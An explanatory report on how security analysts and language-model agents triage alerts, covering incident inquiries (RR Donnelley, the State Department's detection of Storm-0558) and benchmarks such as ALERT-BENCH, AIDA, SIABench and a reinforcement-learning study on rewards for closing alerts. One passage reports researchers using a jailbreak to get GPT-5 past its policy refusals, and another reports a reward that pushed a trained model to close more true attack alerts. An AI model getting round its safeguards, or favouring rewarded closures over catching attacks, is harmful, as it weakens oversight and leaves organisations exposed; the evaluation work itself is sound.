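R.R. Donnelley (RRD) paid a contractor to monitor its security alerts. On 29 November 2021, the contractor escalated three alerts to RRD's security team, according to Cooley's *SEC Settles Charges Against RR Donnelley Related to Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*. The contractor attached reports and pointed to an article that linked the malware to earlier ransomware attacks, according to JD Supra's *The SEC's Regulation of Cybersecurity*. RRD's staff reviewed the alerts and, relying partly on the contractor, left the affected devices on the network. RRD's detection systems kept raising alerts for about four weeks.

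The intruders encrypted computers and stole data. The SEC accused RRD of a "fail[ure] to execute a timely response" (quoted in Baker, Cruz and Dikkers, 2024, *SEC Settlement*), and RRD agreed to pay a penalty of about $2.1 million.

The SEC's complaint is about slowness, which doesn't establish that anyone explained the alerts away. A team can be slow because it thinks an alert is harmless, because it takes the alert seriously but has nobody free, or because it thinks the contractor is handling it. The lawyers' accounts of the case don't attribute any innocent explanation to RRD's staff. The contractor's material should also have made an innocent explanation harder to accept, because it tied the malware to ransomware from the start. Interviewees in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues complained about alerts with too little content to judge, whereas these alerts came with an explanation.

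The contractor evidently thought these three alerts mattered, because it had picked them out of what Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Charges R.R. Donnelley for Ransomware Attack Response* describes as a high monthly volume of complex alerts. Deference to the contractor's judgment therefore doesn't easily explain why the company set them aside. Each side may have expected the other to act. If so, adding a second reviewer made the response worse.

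The SEC charged RRD with poor disclosure and accounting controls, and wasn't trying to reconstruct the analysts' thinking. Two of its commissioners objected that the case stretched accounting law to cover cybersecurity. RRD settled, so no court tested the SEC's account of events.

### How the State Department caught an intrusion

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at organisations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has already logged in. The service accepted the forged tokens because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, so the intruders looked like valid users. They sometimes connected through servers near their targets, probably to blend in with normal activity.

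According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department was the first victim to notice the attackers, whom Microsoft hadn't detected. The attackers eventually reached mailboxes at 22 organisations. The board was a US government body, with members from industry, that investigated major cyber incidents.

The department's SOC noticed odd access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day an analyst saw several alerts from a rule the SOC had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule uses a log of each time a program opens items in a mailbox. The SOC had recorded which applications normally did this and how each usually behaved, so that the rule could alert on departures from that pattern.

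The SOC could easily have dismissed the alerts. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that they "showed activity that could have been considered normal", and the same rule had produced false positives before. The SOC rated the alerts as only a moderate-level event, but it contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday, and the two worked through the holiday weekend. By Monday they had confirmed that someone had broken into six accounts. The department later found seven more, and the intruders took about 60,000 of its emails in all.

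The rule accounts for part of the difference from the other cases. Its alerts gave the application's identity, details about it and the mailbox involved, so an analyst who suspected a harmless cause, such as a new email program, could check. Hospital C and the HSE had alerts that named an attack tool, which is stronger evidence of an attack than an unfamiliar application, but nobody there followed them up.

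The analysts also looked at whose mailboxes were involved and quickly realised that the affected staff were supporting the secretary of state's forthcoming trip to Beijing. A software fault would be unlikely to affect that particular group, whereas a Chinese intelligence operation would have an obvious interest in it. This kind of check can separate an innocent reading from a hostile one, and it relied on knowing what people in the department were working on, which wasn't in the log.

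Like State, Hospital C sought outside help, and RRD relied partly on its contractor. Hospital C's supplier answered by pointing to what the antivirus software had done, while Microsoft opened its own investigation and had records that State couldn't see. State's SOC was also willing to contact Microsoft before it was sure of a breach. Under the rule Tan described at IHiS, the same alerts wouldn't have been reportable, because nobody had yet confirmed a breach.

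State detected the intrusion partly because it had bought a premium Microsoft licence that included the mailbox log, and because its SOC had three years' experience of investigating unusual mailbox access. Government threat hunters also happened to be working there already. The Commerce Department didn't have the licence. Intruders entered its mailboxes on 6 June, and it learned of this only when Microsoft told it on 23 June. Its analysts had no such alert to dismiss, so comparing them with State's analysts doesn't show how good their judgement was.

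The account of State's reasoning is also thin. It comes largely from the department's own briefings to the board, and the department had no reason to dwell on luck when describing its own success. The board doesn't explain which innocent causes the analysts considered that Friday or how they ruled them out. Several alerts had arrived together, a day after the first anomalies, which may have been enough to make them look different from the earlier false alarms.

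After the detection, the investigators agreed that there had been an attack but settled too early on explanations of how it happened. Microsoft assumed at first that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices, and didn't discover the forged tokens until 26 June. Its early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to spend two days collecting devices from victims, which turned up nothing. In September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post saying that the intruders had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that Windows saves when it crashes. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024.

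### Why inquiries can't give an error rate

These cases are on record because governments and boards order inquiries into disasters, not into alerts that an analyst closed correctly. This selection makes analysts' reasoning look worse than it may be in general.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations follow the advice that Hospital C received. Each finds an attack tool, learns that its antivirus software has removed it, and does nothing more. In 990 cases the problem is over. In the other ten the attacker is still inside, and in two of those the damage is bad enough to bring an inquiry. Someone who reads only the inquiries will see two organisations that were wrong to trust the software, even though trusting it was right 99% of the time. That reader will also miss the other eight false closures, including any in which the victim never found out.

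The same problem affects the success stories, because the State Department's decision became public only after the alert led to a major espionage case. If the alert had been another false alarm, the analysts would have lost a weekend and nobody outside would have heard of it. The board does not report how many false alarms "Big Yellow Taxi" had raised before then, or how many hours the SOC spent on them. Without those figures, it is hard to estimate how much analyst time another organisation would need to investigate every alert.

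PwC's review partly avoids this difficulty because it covers organisations that stopped the attack as well as some that didn't. The Department of Health's quick response might have gone unnoticed if the HSE hadn't failed so badly the next day. The organisations differed in size, staff and software, and PwC looked closely at only a sample of the hospitals, so two out of four shouldn't be treated as an error rate. But reviewing everyone the same attacker targeted gives a fairer comparison than studying only the worst-hit victim.

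The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts, and the HSE couldn't recover it. Nobody can now establish which detections appeared on the central console before 14 May, so we can't know everything that staff could have seen. PwC relied on documents and interviews for the rest and didn't independently verify everything it received.

Inquiries show how a warning changes as it passes between people much better than the Eindhoven experiment does. Each analyst in that experiment judged planted alerts alone, so the results can't show what a colleague would have done with an escalation. At Hospital C, a suspicion of malicious activity became a low risk after one exchange with a supplier, and at the HSE, a supplier's report of unhandled threats became a request to restart some servers. Both would be easy to turn into experiments. A researcher could plant a Cobalt Strike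 alert in a working SOC, tell half the analysts that the antivirus software had removed the file, and count how many in each group asked how the file got there.

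## Benchmarks of how often language models close true alerts

Researchers can plant alerts for a language model much as Kersten and colleagues did for analysts in Eindhoven, but on a far larger scale. In ALERT-BENCH, the most detailed test so far, Tsegai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts using five different methods. With every method, the model closed at least 40% of the alerts that an attacker had set off. In other tests, newer models have closed anywhere from none of the true alerts to more than half. These results differ partly because the tests used different alerts and only some required the model to find the evidence itself.

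### How a model investigates an alert

A language model can't read a SOC's logs unless developers connect it to tools, and a model connected to tools is called an agent. The agent receives the text of an alert and a list of searches it may run. It requests a search, such as one for all activity from a certain address in the past hour. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests another search or gives a verdict with its reasons.

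Access to log searches greatly changed the models' verdicts in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026). Four small models received an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", about a web server on which somebody was guessing passwords. With just the alert and a summary of network events, no model called the activity malicious in any of its 100 attempts. Most answers were "uncertain", but Google's Gemma 3 called it benign every time and Alibaba's Qwen3 did so 35 times. Once the models could search the logs, they called it malicious in 81% to 100% of attempts and benign in at most 4%.

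The test repeated a single attack many times, and the researchers' instructions listed repeated login failures among the things to look for. GPT-5-mini identified the attack correctly every time, but it also answered "uncertain" every time on logs from a quiet period, so a SOC that used it would still have had to check every harmless alert by hand.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH from a public dataset of recorded computer and network activity in which the attacker's actions are marked. They replayed four days of it through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled the resulting alerts. An alert counted as attack-related if it matched a marked action, and as benign otherwise. The model started with one alert, chose its own searches, and had to either escalate or dismiss the alert, with no option to answer "uncertain".

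Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attack-related. The 1,022 benign ones were mostly successful email logins, ordinary encrypted connections and generic notices from a network monitor. GPT-4.1 investigated every alert once with each method. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | How it works | True alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
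| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70%) | 69 |

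Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best, and Chain-of-Verification, the most elaborate, did worst, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert. The analysts in Eindhoven who worked in their usual way closed 34% of planted attack alerts, but they were new interns judging malware alerts on a different network, so comparing their rate with the models' doesn't show whether people or models are better at triage.

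### What happened during the investigations

Tsegai and colleagues kept transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and compared the ones that caught attacks with the ones that didn't. The clearest difference was whether any search had returned a record. The table shows the share of attack alerts that GPT-4.1 closed when a search had returned a record and when none had, for three of the methods.

| Method | No search returned a record | At least one search returned a record |
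|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

An empty search is evidence that an alert is harmless only if a real attack would probably have left something for that search to find. Many of the model's searches didn't meet this condition. In one investigation from a second set of recordings, an attacker had triggered the alert by trying a long list of web addresses to see which existed. The model searched for the one address named in the alert, which the attacker had requested only once. It found nothing but the original alert and closed it. Searching for other requests from the same source would have been better.

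Closing an alert after finding nothing was still correct most of the time. Across the five methods, 937 such closures were correct and 211 were wrong. True alerts are much rarer in a real queue, so nearly all such closures there would be correct, and developers and SOC managers would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Some evidence suggests that the empty results caused the closures, but the transcripts aren't enough to prove it, because attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps to explain why it did worse overall. It also escalated less often as the number of empty results increased, from 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches was empty to 11.9% after two empty ones.

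Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 right ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly escalations of harmless alerts. With Chain-of-Verification, the model caught 121 attack alerts before the review and 67 after it. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had.

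None of the methods consistently investigated more before closing an alert than before escalating it. The average number of searches before the two verdicts differed by at most 25%. Four of the methods had found less when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Closing should require more evidence than escalating, since a closed alert may never get a second look.

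The available searches could have caught most of the missed attacks. At least one of the five methods escalated each of 199 of the 225 attack alerts. The methods used the same model and logs, so many of the false closures must have come from which searches the model happened to choose and how it read the results.

### AIDA and the higher bar for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to prevent these mistakes. It uses the same language model in three roles, each with different instructions, and a conventional program to run the searches.

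1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and records each result in a shared log, where it marks empty searches separately from searches that failed to run.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
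4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It can escalate the alert, close it, or send the Strategist back for more evidence, for up to three rounds in total.

The standard of evidence is deliberately different for escalating and closing an alert. The Judge needs concrete signs of an attack to escalate, but it can close an alert if it has either a positive reason to think the activity harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. The instructions state that missing an attack is worse than escalating a harmless alert, and that finding no related events isn't enough to clear an alert.

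In one example, an employee's email account had logged in seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating because this looked like a script using a stolen password. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would produce the same records. The Judge agreed and correctly closed the alert as harmless.

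On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the earlier methods, but most of the additional alerts were true. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it sent were harmless. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 500 alerts a day would pay roughly $55 a day.

The debate between the three roles probably isn't what reduced the false closures. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and every time it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist had wrongly dismissed. It also never asked for a second round. Tsegai and colleagues tested the roles separately on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related:

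| Version | True alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth as much text. Removing the Adversary did not significantly change the overall score. Removing the Judge, which left the decision to the Adversary, made the score significantly worse because it led to more needless escalations.

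The improvement over the older methods must therefore come largely from the Strategist. It differs from them in its instructions, which include the warnings about empty searches and the consequences of missing an attack, and in the tidier records it receives. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. If the instructions caused most of the improvement, a SOC could get much of the benefit by adding a few paragraphs to a simple agent's instructions.

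Some of the gain also comes from a greater willingness to escalate. Direct-Prompt had an extremely strict threshold, escalating only one harmless alert in 1,022. By the signal detection method used earlier for analysts, it would have caught about 86% of attack alerts, with no better judgement, if its threshold had been loose enough to escalate 12 harmless ones, as AIDA did. AIDA caught 97%. The estimate is rough because it depends on Direct-Prompt's single needless escalation, but it suggests that a looser threshold accounts for more than half of the improvement.

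AIDA also got fewer empty search results. Each of the older methods got at least one in 97 or more of the 225 attack investigations, compared with ten investigations for AIDA. AIDA closed four of those ten, more than half of its seven misses. It therefore seems better at choosing searches, but the evidence that it reads empty results more carefully is weaker.

The same procedure's results vary widely by model. On the 300-alert set, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 9B closed four of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as GPT-4.1. Google's Gemma 4 closed none but escalated about 31 harmless alerts. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B closed 49 of the 54. Buyers can therefore learn little about the false-closure rate from a vendor's description of its multi-agent design unless it also names the model.

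### Whether closing a scan is a mistake

The biggest weakness of ALERT-BENCH is the kind of attack it contains. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an attacker trying many web addresses to see which ones existed, and 94 came from scans for known weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Many SOCs would close alerts like these 220 as attack attempts, and doing so was nearly always safe at the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied.

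ALERT-BENCH counts every such closure as an error, whether the model recognised the scan and judged that it had failed or mistook it for a broken link. Only in the second case has the model accepted an innocent explanation for an attack. In the first, it has applied a different policy from the benchmark's. Tsegai and colleagues don't separate the two, so the 40% figure overstates how often GPT-4.1 was fooled, by an unknown amount. The scans in this scenario belonged to an attack that went further, which is a good argument for escalating them, but a tier-1 analyst looking at one alert wouldn't know that.

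Only five of the attack alerts were unrelated to web scanning. Three came from scans for other services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights on a machine. AIDA missed all three scan alerts and one of the two administrator-rights alerts. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, and the benchmark has only two examples of an attacker gaining administrator rights, the sort of activity a SOC most needs to catch.

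The harmless alerts were also easy to tell apart from the scans. All 220 web-scanning alerts came from two detection rules for web server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing everything else, without reading any logs, would have caught 220 attack alerts with no needless escalations, slightly better than AIDA's 218 with 12 needless escalations. Nobody would know this in advance, and on a real web server ordinary visitors cause errors too. But because the rules separate the two groups in this sample, ALERT-BENCH rarely tests the hardest judgement in triage, which is telling an attacker from an employee when both have set off the same rule.

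Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and needlessly escalated two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but both recordings come from the same collection, and there are no figures for the older methods on the second recording.

GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, about a year and a half before the study appeared in October 2026. The results are better evidence of how an agent's design affects its mistakes than of what current models can do.

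### Why SIABench gives much better results

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower false-closure rates for newer models than GPT-4.1 had with the five earlier methods. Its benchmark, SIABench, includes 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. For each alert, the model received a recording of the surrounding traffic, usually about 10,000 packets, and had to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

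| Model | True alerts recognised, first set | True alerts recognised, second set | Harmless alerts recognised, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 80 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 46 of 80 |

GPT-5's false-closure rate on the first set was 4%. That is similar to AIDA's 3.1% on ALERT-BENCH and about a tenth of the rate for the best of the five earlier methods there. Better models probably explain some of the improvement over those methods. But even GPT-4o-mini, a small model older than GPT-4.1, had a rate of only 14%, so the tasks must also differ in difficulty.

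One reason is that Jajodia and colleagues gave the models the evidence. A model could still misread a traffic recording, but it couldn't close an alert because it had searched the wrong machine or hour and found nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Direct-Prompt and ReAct still closed about 30% of attack alerts on ALERT-BENCH when their searches returned records.

The task was also different. In SIABench, a model that recognises a failed scan can correctly call the alert a true positive, whereas in ALERT-BENCH it also had to decide that the scan was worth an analyst's time. Many of the attacks were noisy, such as password guessing and attempts to overwhelm a server with traffic. The harmless alerts came from recordings of ordinary activity, such as video and audio traffic, so few of them involved an administrator doing exactly what an attacker would do.

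True alerts made up half of the first set and a seventh of the second. A model that judges each alert in a fresh session doesn't see how rare attacks are, so its false-closure rate needn't change in a real queue, but the burden on analysts does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly called 7 of 80 harmless alerts true. At that rate, a queue of 10,000 alerts with ten true ones would produce about 870 needless escalations. If a SOC couldn't handle that many, it would have to make the model escalate less readily, which would raise its false-closure rate. GPT-5 judged all 80 harmless alerts correctly, but even that result is statistically compatible with a few hundred needless escalations in such a queue.

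The samples are also small. GPT-5 got 48 out of 50 right, so its actual false-closure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. With four out of five right, the plausible range is 4% to 62%.

SIABench also contains 25 longer and much harder investigations, with 229 questions, in which the model has to work out what an intruder did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average case, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. Older models often gave up. GPT-4o abandoned about a quarter of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts, while GPT-5 abandoned fewer than 1%. GPT-5 sometimes refused on policy grounds, so Jajodia and colleagues had to use a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to make it complete every case. A SOC would need to decide how to handle alerts that the model refuses to investigate.

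### Tests on alerts from working SOCs

ALERT-BENCH and SIABench both use recordings made for research. The security company CrowdStrike argues in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that public benchmarks like these don't measure whether AI can recognise real attackers in real data. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the argument because it owns a great deal of such data, but the argument holds for these two benchmarks.

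Wei and colleagues tested their multi-agent system, CORTEX, on records of investigations from working SOCs. One agent decides what kind of alert it is, others gather evidence using a procedure for that kind, and a last one gives the verdict. If any of the procedures calls for escalation, the system escalates. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines sensitivity and precision:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision ÷ (sensitivity + precision)

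For alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. The researchers don't report sensitivity, the share of true alerts that CORTEX caught. An F1 of 0.78 could mean that it closed no true alerts and escalated many harmless ones, or that it closed as many as 36% of true alerts and escalated no harmless ones. The reported "false-positive rate", which fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, doesn't show which is true. The researchers define it using alerts that the system called non-actionable and analysts didn't, which sounds more like a measure of mistaken closures. Several of them work for Fluency Security, a company in this business.

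CrowdStrike's own researchers give clearer figures in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026). They tested five models on 1,000 real alerts from Windows computers, which human analysts had labelled malicious or benign. The models couldn't search any logs and saw one record per alert, with details such as which programs had run and how common they were.

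| Model | Malicious alerts called benign | Benign alerts called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 50% | 19% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 33% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest general-purpose model in the test, called more than half of the malicious alerts benign. Khanna and colleagues note that its overall accuracy, 67%, was hardly better than that of NVIDIA's much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, and conclude that greater general ability doesn't automatically carry over to this task.

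The table supports a somewhat different reading, in which Opus was much better at telling the two kinds of alert apart (a d′ of about 1.8, against Nano's 0.8) but had a much stricter threshold for calling something malicious. If Opus had been as ready as Nano to raise an alarm, it would have caught about 93% of the malicious alerts, assuming the bell curves of signal detection theory fit the data. Accuracy doesn't show this because about 60% of the alerts in the sample were malicious, which heavily penalises a model that expects most alerts to be harmless. In a real queue most alerts usually are harmless, so the same strictness would look like good judgement.

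Khanna and colleagues also trained a version of Nano on several hundred thousand labelled alerts, together with a second model that estimates how likely each verdict is to be right. Analysts had said they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closures were correct, so the researchers set the system to meet that target on two weeks of alerts. On the following week's alerts, only 90.8% of its confident closures were correct, and analysts had labelled the rest malicious.

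At an earlier stage of the project, the researchers used software that rewrites a model's instructions to make it more accurate. With the rewritten instructions, the model reached 87.5% accuracy, but it relied on rigid cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign whenever a measure of how common the activity was reached 70. The Eindhoven analyst took a similar shortcut by closing an alert because it involved fewer than 50 packets. The researchers rejected the instructions with cut-offs as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, although the replacement scored only 72% before further training.

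As with Microsoft's GUIDE dataset, all of these scores measure agreement with analysts, who may themselves have closed some true alerts.

### Newer models and harder searches

Models do far worse when they have to look for an attack without an alert to start from. Security Today (2026) reports on a benchmark from the security company Simbian in which agents search logs for malicious events without being told how many there are. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 2% of them, often because they judged the search complete too early. Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash, but each run cost about 100 times as much. The benchmark tests hunting rather than triage, so the 98% miss rate is not a false-closure rate. Stopping too early would be just as harmful in triage, though, because the agent would then close the alert.

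*HIDBench* (2026) tests whether models can find intrusions in records of computer activity. Leading models did well on clean data and rarely raised false alarms, but their results diverged as the harmless activity became heavier and harder to distinguish from the attack. A model's score on clean data may therefore poorly predict its performance on a busy company network.

Elastic's benchmark grades a model's searches as well as its verdict. A model that gives the right answer without making the necessary checks can score at most 6 out of 10. An agent that declares a file clean without looking it up therefore loses points even if the file is harmless, which wouldn't happen if only the final answer were graded. But the triage questions all concern one simulated intrusion, so the benchmark can't measure a false-closure rate, and a model that called every alert an attack would get every verdict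 right.

None of these tests measured a false-closure rate for the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent leading model with a published result on real alerts is Claude Opus 4.6, which had to judge them without searching logs. Newer models may well search more persistently, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. That would not necessarily make them escalate more readily, because Opus's false closures seem to have come mainly from its strict threshold for escalating, which developers can change through instructions, without a more capable model.

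## Experiments on what leads a model to close a true alert

To find out why a model closes true alerts, researchers have to change one thing, such as the background information the model receives, and run the same alerts again. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, did this with a simulated company that keeps a record of every planted attack. In the main test, two Google models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the company's software had detected.

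Few other studies of alert triage vary one factor at a time. The closest experiments on earlier verdicts and reassuring descriptions come from code review, where a model decides whether code contains a security flaw.

### A simulated company

The company has 200 employees and 343 devices, and its systems produce about 415,000 log records a day. Canale modelled it on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulator plants 26 types of attack, including stolen login sessions and insiders who misuse emergency access, and labels every log record that belongs to an attack. It also generates legitimate activity that looks much the same, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

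The main test covered two days during which the company launched a service, reorganised its teams and had a holiday. Detection software combined weak warning signs into 114 alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the log records behind it and some facts about the person or machine involved. It could answer "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A verdict of "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 70% closed the alert.

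| Model | False alarms left open (of 49) | Attack alerts closed (of 59) | Attacks left with no alert (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 31 (53%) | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 5 | 21 (36%) | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe warnings going straight to analysts | 3 | 22 (37%) | 9 (23%) |

In all 59 attack alerts, the records that the model saw included part of the attack. When a model closed one of these alerts, it had read the relevant records as innocent. No answer cited a log record that wasn't there. These mistakes differ from those in ALERT-BENCH, where GPT-4.1 often closed an alert after an empty search.

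The 90% figure slightly overstates how well the models did. Eight of the 49 alerts counted as false alarms involved an attack that had begun before scoring started, so closing them wasn't clearly right.

### Why lost attacks are the better count

An attack can set off several alerts. If a model closes one of four, analysts still have three chances to notice the attack. If the attack set off only one alert, closing it removes the attack from their queue. The table shows that the number of attack alerts closed can rise while the number of attacks lost falls. When severe warnings bypassed Gemini 4, it closed one more attack alert than before, but three fewer attacks were lost.

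The difference matters even more when one attack produces most of the alerts. At the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied, a single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts, and a Bitcoin-mining attack produced one. A model that closed only the Bitcoin alert would have a false-closure rate below 0.1% but would miss one of the three attacks.

Counting lost attacks can still understate the harm, because an attack isn't counted as lost if any of its alerts stays open. An analyst may misjudge that alert too, or reach it hours after the one the model closed.

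### Identity context and log searches

Canale then removed the facts about people and machines, such as an employee's job and usual hours, or whether they were on call. Flash-Lite left 22 attacks in the analysts' queue when it had these facts and 15 when it didn't, with the same number of false alarms both times. Removing them therefore made the model worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, not just readier to close alerts. An analyst who can't check an innocent explanation can send the alert to someone who can. The model could have answered "needs review" but often closed the alert instead.

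In another version, the models looked up records and background facts themselves instead of receiving a prepared summary. Flash-Lite left 34 attacks open, up from 22, but it also left 28 false alarms open, up from 4. Gemini 4 left 30 attacks open, up from 27, and 14 false alarms, up from 5. Because false alarms rose so much, the search tools may only have made the models more willing to escalate. Eilertsen and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from log searches, but their models started with almost no information about the alert.

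### A reward that favours closing

Canale also trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to do triage. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers to labelled alerts. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each alert, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The program scored verdicts as follows, with smaller adjustments for the log records that the model cited:

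| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose an alert has probability p of being an attack. Closing it scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. For ten alerts that each have a 30% chance of being an attack, closing them all scores about 7 − 3 = 4 points but misses about three attacks, while sending them all for review scores about 1.5 points and misses none.

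"Malicious" becomes the best answer once the chance of an attack passes 50%, so asking for a review is the best choice only between 40% and 50%. A SOC would want a much wider range for review. If the penalty for closing an attack were 100 instead of 1, closing would be the best choice only when the chance of an attack was below about 1%.

Canale started six reinforcement-learning runs from the same supervised model to test the effect on attack types left out of training.

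| Training | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed (of 83) | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | False alarms closed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the examples | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (range of six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |

All six runs made the model close more alerts of every kind. In signal detection theory, this change was mostly a stricter threshold for escalating. On familiar attacks, d′ was about 2.5 before reinforcement learning and between 2.5 and 2.9 afterwards, so the model hadn't become worse at recognising them. A second pass through the labelled examples improved recognition, raising d′ to about 3.2 on familiar attacks and from 1.6 to 2.3 on unfamiliar ones.

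Canale hypothesizes that the reward caused this. The model may have learned that closing an alert is rewarded when an attack seems fairly unlikely, and unfamiliar attacks probably seem least likely to it. Its reported probabilities can't confirm or rule this out, because it gave 90% confidence in every answer, as all its training examples had done.

As a direct test, Canale repeated two of the runs with the penalty for closing an attack raised from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even point from 40% to about 15%. Closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The training method partly explains the mixed results. It compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their scores, so if one answer closes an attack and the other seven ask for a review, the closure counts against the model just as heavily with a penalty of 1 as with a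 penalty of 5.

When the training data included every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced closures of attack alerts from 27% to 16%. This result also doesn't fit a simple version of the hypothesis, though Canale ran the experiment only once. Perhaps the reward moves a model towards a certain closure rate, whether the model starts above or below it. The results for unfamiliar attacks also depend heavily on one type, the use of emergency access when there is no emergency, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts. This type is particularly hard because legitimate engineers also use emergency access during outages.

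Many SOCs also reward closing, with a weaker penalty for mistakes. The managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed mostly tracked ticket counts and closing times, not whether closures were correct. A SOC can also penalise only the closed attacks it discovers, whereas Canale's program could penalise every one. Suppose a SOC scored its analysts as Canale scored the model, but discovered only a quarter of the attacks they closed and counted the rest as correct closures. Closing an alert that was certainly an attack would then score 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, the same as sending it for review, and closing any less certain alert would score more. None of the experiments on analysts described earlier varied the reward for closing alerts, so there is no measure of how strongly people respond to this incentive.

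A company can prevent the reward alone from determining which alerts get closed. Khanna and colleagues gave CrowdStrike's triage model 1 point for matching the analyst's label and 0 otherwise, so "benign" scores higher on average whenever the chance of an attack is below 50%. But an alert is closed only if a second model is also highly confident in the "benign" verdict. This safeguard fell short of its target on later alerts.

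### Attacks unlike the training data

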